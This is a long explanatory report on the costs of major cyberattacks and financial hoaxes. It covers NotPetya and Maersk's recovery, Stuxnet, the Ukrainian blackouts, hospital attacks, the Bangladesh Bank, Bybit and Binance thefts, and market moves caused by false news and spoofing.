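Computers infected with NotPetya displayed a demand for payment in bitcoin, as if they had been hit by ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Criminals who use ransomware need a way to restore the files, because people stop paying once they hear that victims who paid didn't get their files back. NotPetya encrypted the index that a computer uses to find its files, and *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that its makers had not designed it to keep track of the keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*, therefore considered "destructive" more accurate than "ransomware". The payment demand was probably meant to make a state attack look like an ordinary crime.

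Banks said in 2025 that Microsoft found a way to break the encryption, but it worked on only one machine at a time, which was no use to a company with tens of thousands of them.

NotPetya's main target was Ukraine. Steinberg and his colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business there, while Crosignani and colleagues describe the spread abroad as inadvertent. Either way, the attackers had little control over where NotPetya spread, since it also infected the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom. Ukrainian police seized the accounting firm's servers a week later, but by then the program had already spread through most of the networks it could reach.

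### How Maersk recovered

NotPetya stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. The cranes and ships were undamaged, but staff could not tell where each container should go, and customers could not book new shipments. Lorries queued outside the gates, and refrigerated containers needed emergency power to keep their contents from spoiling.

Maersk had backups of most individual servers but none of its directory, the record of who may use which machine. It could not rebuild the network without that record. About 150 servers around the world each held a copy, and the company relied on the working copies to restore any that failed. NotPetya wiped them all within minutes, except one that was offline because of a power cut at its office.

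Most accounts place that office in Ghana. According to Steinberg and colleagues, its internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. But Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, places the office in Lagos, as does Maersk's former security chief, Andy Powell, quoted in Dark Reading. Banks and Powell were in a better position to know, though the stop in Nigeria could explain the confusion. The accounts agree that the power cut was luck. Banks thinks the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

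Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but needed two to three months to recover fully. In the meantime its staff kept paper records and took bookings through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts. Its shipping volume fell by only about 20 per cent. Banks says that 95 per cent of containers still arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. They trusted the company and knew why it couldn't do the paperwork.

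Manual work thus prevented most of the harm that a complete loss of computers might have caused. But it depended on help from about 10,000 people from the consultancy Deloitte and the computer company IBM, and from engineers Maersk borrowed from companies that had escaped the attack. If an attack had disabled most large companies at once, there would have been nobody to borrow. Even in 2017, a plan to send out clean software on memory sticks failed at first because no shop had enough of them.

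Defenders also learned from the attack. Maersk installed systems that automatically disconnect a suspicious machine. When a related program called Bad Rabbit later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it spread no further through the company.

### Where the $10 billion comes from

The White House's statement describes the damage only as "billions of dollars". The larger figure comes from an internal assessment that Tom Bossert, a former presidential adviser, confirmed to *Wired*. The government never published the assessment's method.

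Others have tried to build a total from separate losses. Crosignani and colleagues, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that had reported costs, and estimated what those companies' customers lost. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, added up public loss figures for companies, insurance and Ukraine.

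| What the estimate counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| White House assessment, method unpublished | $10 billion |
| Costs reported by eight listed companies (Crosignani and colleagues) | $1.8 billion |
| Lost profits of those companies' customers (same study) | $7.3 billion |
| Company losses, insurance data and up to $560 million in Ukraine (Irregular Warfare Initiative) | $4.9 billion |

The customers' losses are the largest item that anyone has tried to measure, and the least certain. Economists compared how profits changed at firms that bought from the eight companies with how they changed at similar firms that did not, and attributed the difference to the attack, as Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, explains. The first version of the study put the loss at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*), and the revision a year later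 halved that estimate.

The two parts of the study add up to $9.1 billion, close to the White House's figure, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The study misses some losses because it leaves out Ukraine, where the attack hit hardest, and every unlisted company. It may also overcount others. When one firm cannot deliver, a rival may get the order, so the world as a whole loses less than the firm does. Some sales were only delayed. The German company Beiersdorf, for example, moved 35 million euros of sales from one quarter to the next.

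Even a single company's loss is hard to estimate. Merck's accounts list $410 million of lost sales over 2017 and 2018. Crosignani and colleagues give $670 million for 2017 alone, including repairs and manufacturing costs, and the Columbia study gives $870 million. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded warlike acts, but an appeals court sided with Merck. Maersk's chairman put its costs at $250 million to $300 million. Adam Banks, Maersk's head of technology during the attack, said in 2019 that it had lost $350 million in revenue, and in 2025 he put the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. If both of his figures are right, the attack cost Maersk over a billion dollars, more than three times the chairman's estimate.

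A total of several billion dollars therefore seems well supported, and $10 billion is possible.

The world economy easily absorbed even a $10 billion loss, as Johansmeyer argues. He uses a test from insurance scholars, who count an event as severe if it costs between 0.2 and 2 per cent of a country's GDP, and finds that Russia's losses fell far below that range. He does not apply the test to Ukraine, whose GDP was about $112 billion in 2017. A loss of $560 million there would be 0.5 per cent of GDP, which is within the range.

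### Code that damages machinery

NotPetya erased data but did not damage machinery. The best-known program that broke equipment is Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. It attacked the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors while showing operators normal readings, so they could not see why the machines were failing. Outside experts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

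News reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. The attackers needed to know exactly which controllers and motors the Natanz plant used and how its engineers had arranged the centrifuges. They reportedly tested the code on real centrifuges of the same type. The plant was also cut off from the internet, so somebody had to carry the program inside, probably on a memory stick or a contractor's laptop. Stuxnet spread to around 100,000 other computers but did almost no harm there, because it acted only when it detected the equipment it targeted.

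For all this work, Iran's enrichment soon recovered, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years.

The first power cut known to have been caused by hacking needed less specialised knowledge. On 23 December 2015 attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off substations, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours. They had entered the companies' networks months earlier through emails with infected attachments, and studied how the operators worked. They also wiped computers and jammed a telephone line that customers used to report faults. The companies sent engineers to the substations to close the switches by hand, helped by older equipment that still had manual controls.

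A year later the same group used a program called Industroyer to cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Analysts who later studied the code concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable safety devices, which might have let equipment burn out when the power returned, but this attempt failed. The hackers had automated the switching that cut the power, but a longer blackout would have required damage that engineers could not undo by hand. Russian missile strikes have since cut power to far more Ukrainians.

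Cyberattacks can also shut down more ordinary machinery, such as supermarket refrigerators. Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026) reports that an attack that October hit 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U outlets. Paris prosecutors said it had also led to fires. The number of shops hit at once suggests that they shared equipment or a supplier. If so, the attackers would not have had to study each shop separately.

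### Deaths after attacks on hospitals

NotPetya shut the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania out of the computer systems they used for heart care, X-rays and surgery for about a week. American prosecutors described this as a threat to public health but did not allege that anyone died.

The clearest official link between a cyberattack and a death comes from London. In June 2024 a criminal group attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several hospitals there. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. It said a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, but did not say that the patient would otherwise have lived.

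In 2020, a cyberattack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced an ambulance to take a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation but concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

Individual cases rarely show whether a cyberattack caused a death, because patients in emergency care are already in danger, so statistical comparisons are more informative. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients who were already in hospital when the attacks began and were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. The estimate excludes younger patients and people whom ambulances took elsewhere, so the true number could be higher. But it is based on a small number of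 attacks, and even several times as many deaths would be far fewer than in most of the disasters described so far.

Hospitals also have fallbacks. Doctors can write notes on paper, send samples to another laboratory and postpone operations that can wait. These measures delay care, which matters most for patients who need urgent treatment.

### What the attackers put in

States carried out the most destructive of these attacks. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, none of whom has stood trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, four of the six wrote parts of NotPetya. In the indictment, prosecutors also blame the group for the earlier Ukrainian blackouts and for an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

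It took more than four programmers to cause billions of dollars of damage. They had salaries, colleagues and protection from arrest, and they had practised on Ukraine since at least 2015. Britain's cyber centre saw signs of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", according to its assessment reproduced in WiredGov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). Another state's agency, the NSA, had paid for EternalBlue, one of NotPetya's most powerful components.

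Once the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, anyone could use it for free. North Korean hackers used it in May 2017 in the WannaCry attack, which caused about $4 billion in losses and disrupted British hospitals. A security researcher nearly stopped WannaCry by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, but NotPetya had no such weakness.

Criminals without a state's resources can now cause losses of a similar order at a single company. In September 2025, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut its factories, which normally made about 1,000 cars a day, for more than a month (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). A loose group of hackers claimed responsibility. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the cost to the country at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, most likely £1.9 billion (about $2.5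 billion), according to ITPro.

That estimate includes the losses of suppliers and dealers but no ransom. It came from a model in the month after the attack, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the totals for NotPetya. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the centre placed the attack in the third of its five categories, with two above it for more severe attacks.

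Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems to contain the intrusion, so part of the loss came from the shutdown. The damage might have been greater without it, but nobody can say by how much. Maersk faced the same choice when it disconnected its whole network.

The destructive attacks reported in 2026 appear to have cost less than NotPetya, but they increasingly stop companies from working. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a running Reuters tally in which attackers repeatedly got in through a contractor's account or through social engineering, which means deceiving a person instead of breaking a technical defence. Ransoms are small compared with the losses from such stoppages. The largest ransom among the examples in CSIS's *Who Pays?* is the $19 million that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid in 2026, less than one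 per cent of what the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy.

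## Thefts by computer from Bangladesh Bank, Bybit and Binance

A ransomware gang makes money only if its victim agrees to pay. Hackers who can send payment orders in the victim's name don't need that agreement, and they have stolen far larger sums. In 2016, hackers tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest such exchange, in October 2026. American authorities blame North Korea for all three thefts.

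### The payment orders of February 2016

Bangladesh Bank kept part of the country's reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Staff in Dhaka made payments from it by sending orders over SWIFT, a network that carries messages between banks but moves no money itself. The New York Fed normally accepted orders that came through Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT link with the right credentials, so anyone who controlled that link could spend from the account.

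In early 2015, according to a complaint that American prosecutors made public in 2018, the hackers sent emails from an invented job applicant who asked staff to download a CV. They then spent about a year working their way towards the computers connected to SWIFT. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10.

On the night of Thursday 4 February 2016, the hackers sent 35 orders worth $951 million. The weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, the New York Fed closes on Saturday and Sunday, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where the thieves had accounts ready. Their program also disabled a printer that printed a record of each order, which staff took for an ordinary fault. By the time they had fixed it and read the New York Fed's questions about the orders, the Fed had closed for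 the weekend.

The New York Fed paid five orders worth $101 million. Four of them sent $81 million to accounts at a Manila branch of the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC). The fifth sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the hackers had written "fandation" instead of "foundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked for clarification, and Bangladesh Bank got the money back.

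The other 30 orders, worth $850 million, failed partly by luck. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" also appeared on an American sanctions list because of an unrelated shipping business linked to Iran. The word triggered an automatic check, and staff at the New York Fed then looked at the orders more closely. They might have become suspicious anyway, since central banks seldom send millions of dollars to private individuals. But they had already paid four such orders, so the loss could have been several times larger without the automatic check.

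### How the thieves cashed the money

Somebody had opened the Manila accounts in May 2015, using false identity papers and depositing $500 in each, then left them alone until the stolen money arrived. Because of the Monday holiday, Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the payments did not reach the branch in time, and most of the money was gone by the end of Tuesday. A money-transfer firm changed it into pesos. Much of it then went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. Accomplices gambled with it for weeks, and investigators lost track of it once the players exchanged their chips for cash.

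A gambling promoter later returned about $15 million, leaving about $66 million missing. In 2019 a Philippine court convicted the branch manager, Maia Deguito, of money laundering.

The hackers could order the payments from another country, but they needed accomplices in Manila to collect the cash. Gamblers took weeks to pass $81 million through casinos. The hackers had ordered $951 million, which would have taken far longer to pass through the same casinos and attracted much more attention, so they probably could never have kept most of it.

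### What cryptocurrency changed

A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records who controls each unit of a cryptocurrency. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency don't need to wait for a long weekend when banks are closed, because transfers usually become final within minutes, at any hour, and no bank can recall them. The trail of the Bangladeshi money ended in a casino, but anyone can see on the blockchain where stolen coins go next.

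Bybit kept much of its customers' ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, in a wallet that several people had to unlock together. The hackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used. The staff, like the operators at Natanz, were then looking at a display that the attackers controlled. On 21 February 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and his colleagues approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually gave the thieves control of the wallet, which held about 400,000 ether.

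Bybit borrowed enough to cover its customers' balances. In March, Zhou said investigators could still trace 89 per cent of the stolen money. A month later, 28 per cent had "gone dark" and 69 per cent was still traceable, but less than 4 per cent was frozen.

### Binance

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's account of the October theft (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In June 2026 an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said an advertisement had placed the false version above the real one in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

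In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed for a position that did not exist, including a video meeting with the "CEO" of an invented company. The engineer then downloaded code that gave the hackers control of the engineer's computer. On 20 October they used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they started the theft from one of these machines, using the other developer's credentials.

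The hackers first moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) reports that they drained the wallets in about 20 minutes, but Binance recorded the last unauthorised transfer nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, because the hackers had also obtained permissions, and Binance had to invent procedures to revoke them. According to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers' software had destroyed itself and its traces as it ran.

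In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the AI tool, which was Binance's own, was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The history supports this, since the hackers had posed as a job applicant ten years earlier and this time posed as an employer. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX told AsiaOne that experts had warned about fake interviews for years. It is harder to judge how much the tool helped. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer and knew whom to attack next, so they might have reached the wallets without it, though perhaps more slowly.

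The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft two days after it happened. Its statement, quoted by Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, linked the theft to a North Korean campaign the FBI calls TraderTraitor, which it also blames for the Bybit theft. North Korea rejects the accusation.

### Freezing the money

TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* reports that the hackers took assets from ten blockchains. Some were stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps at the value of a dollar. The issuer can block stolen stablecoins, but nobody can block stolen bitcoin or ether.

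The two main stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, froze about $2.4 billion of the money stolen from Binance within about an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). The frozen total later reached $2.85 billion, or 44 per cent of what the analysis firm Elliptic estimates the hackers took. The hackers had taken almost nothing but ether and tokens tied to it from Bybit, which helps explain why so little of that money was frozen.

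Binance still does not have the frozen money back. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites an independent investigator's estimate that about $32 million had been recovered, but that money is in a protected wallet and can be released only by a vote of one blockchain's users. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi let Binance freeze assets worth up to $6.5 billion, which may be the largest publicly known order of its kind, according to Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*. That figure is the maximum Binance may pursue. The order gives Binance a claim on exchanges and people who obey courts, but Binance cannot move the bitcoin without the thieves' keys.

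| Theft | Ordered | Paid out | Returned or frozen | Neither returned nor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | $951 million | $101 million | $35 million returned | $66 million |
| Bybit | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Less than 4% frozen by April 2025 | About $1.4 billion |
| Binance | At least $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.85 billion frozen by 20 November 2026 | About $3.6 billion |

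The Binance row uses Elliptic's valuation of $6.43 billion. Binance puts its loss at $6.34 billion, and the difference is mainly due to how the two value the coins. The last column shows the most the thieves could have kept, and their real gain is probably smaller.

### Turning coins into usable money

Of the $3.6 billion from Binance that nobody had frozen by 20 November, $2.35 billion was still in wallets that investigators had linked to the theft. The thieves had moved the remaining sum, about $1.2 billion, further. Elliptic saw few signs that anyone had turned it into ordinary cash.

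The thieves first converted much of what they stole into ether. They have since been exchanging some of the ether for bitcoin and putting the bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's coins so that outsiders cannot tell whose are whose. Reiner reports that Elliptic had traced at least $247 million into this process by 23 November. Almost all of it went through one coordinator, whose operator refuses to block stolen funds. The hackers used the same method after the Bybit theft.

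The laundering is largely automated. In the first days the thieves moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, and by 20 November they had used more than 27,000 wallets and made 90,000 transactions. According to Greig, Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thinks ordinary programs did this under human supervision, without an AI agent. Automation helps the thieves stay ahead of investigators, but they still eventually need someone to give them money or goods for the coins.

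Barnhart told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If it did so here, the launderers now bear the risk that the coins will be frozen, and people tracking the coins are watching the launderers rather than North Korea. North Korea would have received less than the coins' face value, perhaps much less, because a buyer would want a large discount on coins whose addresses the FBI has published. Nobody outside the deal knows the price, so all estimates of what North Korea gained from the theft are guesses.

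The thieves of 2026 can wait to move what they stole, whereas those who robbed Bangladesh Bank in 2016 needed accomplices in a particular city before a holiday ended. Bitcoin in a wallet does not expire, and nobody can seize it without the key. The 18,270 bitcoins the thieves took directly from Binance had not moved three weeks later. Thieves still can't spend a large sum quickly because they have to launder it, but that delay no longer gives the victim much chance of getting the money back.

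### North Korea's programme

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts thefts since 2017 and dates $7.4 billion of the total to 2026. Binance accounts for about 86 per cent of that year's figure. The analysis firm Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion to suspected North Korean hackers since 2021. Its total is higher over a shorter period, so the two firms evidently disagree about which thefts were North Korea's or how to value them. Chainalysis also found that the average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, though the size of the Binance theft raises the 2026 average.

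The published accounts don't include the number of people who worked on the Binance theft. It took almost five months from the first break-in, and a government protects the people behind it from arrest. They can also fail often, because a sham interview takes a few hours of somebody's time and one success brought in many times what all the failures cost. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

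Binance's customers lost access to their money for several days but did not lose any of it. By 13 November the exchange had used its own funds and insurance reserves to replace everything stolen, and it could bear the loss. Bangladesh Bank also survived. In both cases the thieves mainly moved wealth to themselves, as Reis had done.

The more serious harm may come from what the money buys. American officials say that North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency on nuclear weapons and missiles. The country tested its first nuclear device in 2006, long before these thefts, so they did not create the programme. But billions of dollars in foreign currency could well speed it up, because North Korea is under heavy sanctions.

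## False news and the financial markets

Someone who spreads false news can move money without breaking into a bank's payment computers, because investors who believe the news will move their own money. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and then regained it.

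### Six minutes in April 2013

The message was 71 characters long and went out at 1:07 pm in New York, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*. AP announced at 1:12 that it was false. By about 1:13 shares, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices, the Associated Press (2013) reported, and most share indexes ended the day higher. Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Prices had recovered by then, so the denial mattered more than the suspension.

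American prosecutors blamed the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes the group's usual method of using email to trick people into giving up their passwords. Two of the accused were still at large when The Washington Times (2018) reported their indictment.

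Many people assumed that computers had done the selling. A security specialist told KQED that trading programs scan the news for alarming combinations of words and sell without human approval. The speed of the fall fits this explanation, but Karppi and Crawford warn in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that it is hard to prove, because the crash happened so fast and trading firms keep their programs secret.

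### Why $136 billion was not the loss

Reuters got its figure by taking 0.93 per cent of the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion, as International Business Times explains. WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* gives $121 billion instead. A company's market value is the price of the latest trade multiplied by all its shares, the great majority of which nobody is selling, so neither figure measures what anyone lost.

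Suppose a company has a million shares at $100 each. A false report frightens some owners into selling 10,000 shares at an average of $80, the last of them at $60. At that price, the company's market value has fallen by $40 million. Then the company denies the report and the price returns to $100.

fall in market value = fall in price × all shares = $40 × 1,000,000 = $40 million

sellers' loss = (later price − average price received) × shares sold = $20 × 10,000 = $200,000

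The buyers gained the same $200,000, and the owners of the other 990,000 shares lost nothing. A longer fall in the share price could do more damage, because companies would raise less money by selling shares and lenders might demand repayment from people who had borrowed against theirs.

In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student in California, carried out a hoax involving the technology company Emulex. He had sold short 3,000 of its shares at about $80, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The price rose above $113 instead, leaving him $97,000 down. According to the complaint filed by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2000), he used a college computer to email a false press release to Internet Wire, a distribution company where he had recently worked. The release announced that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that its profit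 was really a loss and that the SEC was investigating.

Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, and a news service repeated it at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading in the stock after Emulex told it the release was false.

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Temporary fall in Emulex's market value | $2.2 billion |
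| Investors' losses | $110 million |
| Jakob's profit | $241,000 |

The middle figure comes from the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001). It equals about $48 for each of the 2.3 million shares traded in those 16 minutes, so it probably measures the sellers' losses without subtracting the buyers' gains. Even so, it is only a twentieth of the fall in market value. Very little of the sellers' money went to Jakob, and most went to strangers who happened to buy at the low prices.

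The shares closed at $105.75, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). FBI agents arrested Jakob within a week, and a judge later sentenced him to 44 months in prison. He also had to give up about $353,000, which went to a fund for the investors and covered about a third of one per cent of their losses.

### The London hoax of 1814

People used false news to manipulate financial markets long before the internet. In the early hours of 21 February 1814, a man in a staff officer's uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and announced that Cossacks had killed Napoleon. He wrote to the admiral at nearby Deal, expecting him to pass the news to London by signal telegraph, but fog prevented this. He then travelled to London, spreading the story on the way. Later that day, three men dressed as French royalist officers drove through the city celebrating.

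The price of omnium, a British government security, rose from about 27½ to above 30, then fell back in the afternoon when no confirmation came. The Stock Exchange investigated and found that a small group had sold more than £1 million of government securities during the rise, most of which they had bought the week before. A jury convicted several people, including Lord Cochrane, a naval hero and member of parliament. Cochrane always denied taking part and received a pardon in 1832.

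The hoaxers needed costumes, carriages and several accomplices, while Jakob needed one email. They also had hours before anyone could contradict them, because reliable news from France had to cross the Channel by boat. Faster communication has made this kind of deception much easier to carry out, but the deception now works for less time.

### Deceiving traders with orders

An order to buy or sell also conveys information, because other traders take a large sell order as a sign that the price may fall. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, exploited this by spoofing the market for the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500. Spoofing means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them.

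On 6 May 2010 Navinder Singh Sarao's program kept false sell orders in the market for more than four hours, according to *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), an announcement by the CFTC, the American futures regulator. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders for the futures contract he was trading. He cancelled them at 2:40 pm New York time. A minute or two later prices collapsed in what became known as the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes, and nearly $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent, then recovered.

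The official report that October did not mention Sarao. It blamed nervous markets and a mutual fund company whose program was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts. Commenting on the report the day it came out, Bart Chilton, one of the regulator's commissioners, put the contracts' value at over $4 billion and wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*). Prosecutors charged Sarao only in 2015.

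Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order within ten price steps of the market and concluded that Navinder Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the 2010 crash. He placed his false orders several price steps away from the best available price so that nobody would accept them by accident. Orders that far away had little or no relationship with later price movements. Aldrich and his colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that another trader's program reacted to Sarao's orders.

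Later that year Sarao pleaded guilty and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. The regulator held that this imbalance led to the crash only in combination with other events. Sarao also admitted successfully manipulating the price on at least 12 days. Only one of those days is known for a crash, so his orders were not enough to cause one, though they may have made a fragile market slightly worse.

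The Chicago exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost at once. Aldrich and his colleagues suspect that the correction of delayed price reports may also have helped. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at wildly distorted prices, which spared many investors a permanent loss. UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016) reports that Sarao allegedly made $850,000 that day. He kept spoofing for almost five more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge eventually sentenced him to a year of home detention and that he forfeited almost $13 million.

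### The tariff pause of April 2025

The largest market swing in this group began with a social media account with about a thousand followers. President Donald Trump had just announced high tariffs on most countries, and share prices were falling sharply. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a television interviewer asked his adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide.

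At 10:11 an account called Hammer Capital posted on X that Trump was considering a tariff pause for every country except China. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes what followed. An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has 850,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the claim about two minutes later. The business channel CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. Each report made the claim look better confirmed, although none added evidence. According to PolitiFact, the website ForexLive was already warning at 10:14 that the source was unclear.

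The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The White House denied the story, and by 10:41 the index had lost $2.5 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. It closed down 0.2 per cent. The $2.4 trillion figure probably overstates the effect of Hammer Capital's post, because the measured period begins three minutes before the post was published. Either some of the rise had another cause or the rumour was already circulating. Whoever ran the account said the news came from "trading desks" and would not explain further, so it is unclear whether anyone invented the story deliberately.

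Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause that excluded China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent. Anyone who had bought at the top of the false rally and kept the shares was then in profit. Most of those who lost money had bought during the rally and sold after the denial.

### An official mistake in March 2026

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Shipping there had almost stopped, so an escort would have meant oil might flow again. The price of American crude fell by as much as 19 per cent, according to *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026). The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House said no escort had taken place. In an interview cited by Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker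 Post* (2026), Wright called it a miscommunication in his department, so it was apparently an error and not a hoax.

The post did not cause the whole fall. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) notes that oil prices were already falling when the post appeared, and American crude still ended the day down 11.9 per cent after the denial, according to Business Today (2026). The $84 million that Roytburg's headline gives as the cost to oil markets was the fall in one fund's market value over ten minutes, not a realised loss or a total for the market.

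### Why the damage was usually brief

In each of these hoaxes and errors, someone with the authority to be believed knew the truth and could quickly say so. AP knew it had not written the message, and White House staff knew there had been no explosion. *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls* (Hetzner, 2023) describes a similar case, in which AI-generated images of an attack on the Pentagon led to another short fall in share prices. A false claim that a company had been hiding debts for years would be harder to refute, because even honest managers would need time to prove it wrong.

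Traders still fall for false reports, despite repeated examples since 2013. They have a reason to act before checking, because anyone who waits for real news to be confirmed gets a worse price. But they also correct the price quickly, because buying a share that has fallen for no reason is an easy way to make money.

### Fears that make themselves true

Unlike a false report of an explosion at the White House, a false report that a bank is about to fail can cause the bank to fail. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and his opening example was a sound bank ruined by a rumour. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled how this happens in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

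Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It holds $20,000 in cash, plus loans that will bring in $90,000 if it waits for borrowers to repay. It can then pay everyone and have $10,000 left. But if it has to sell all the loans today, it will get only $60,000 for them.

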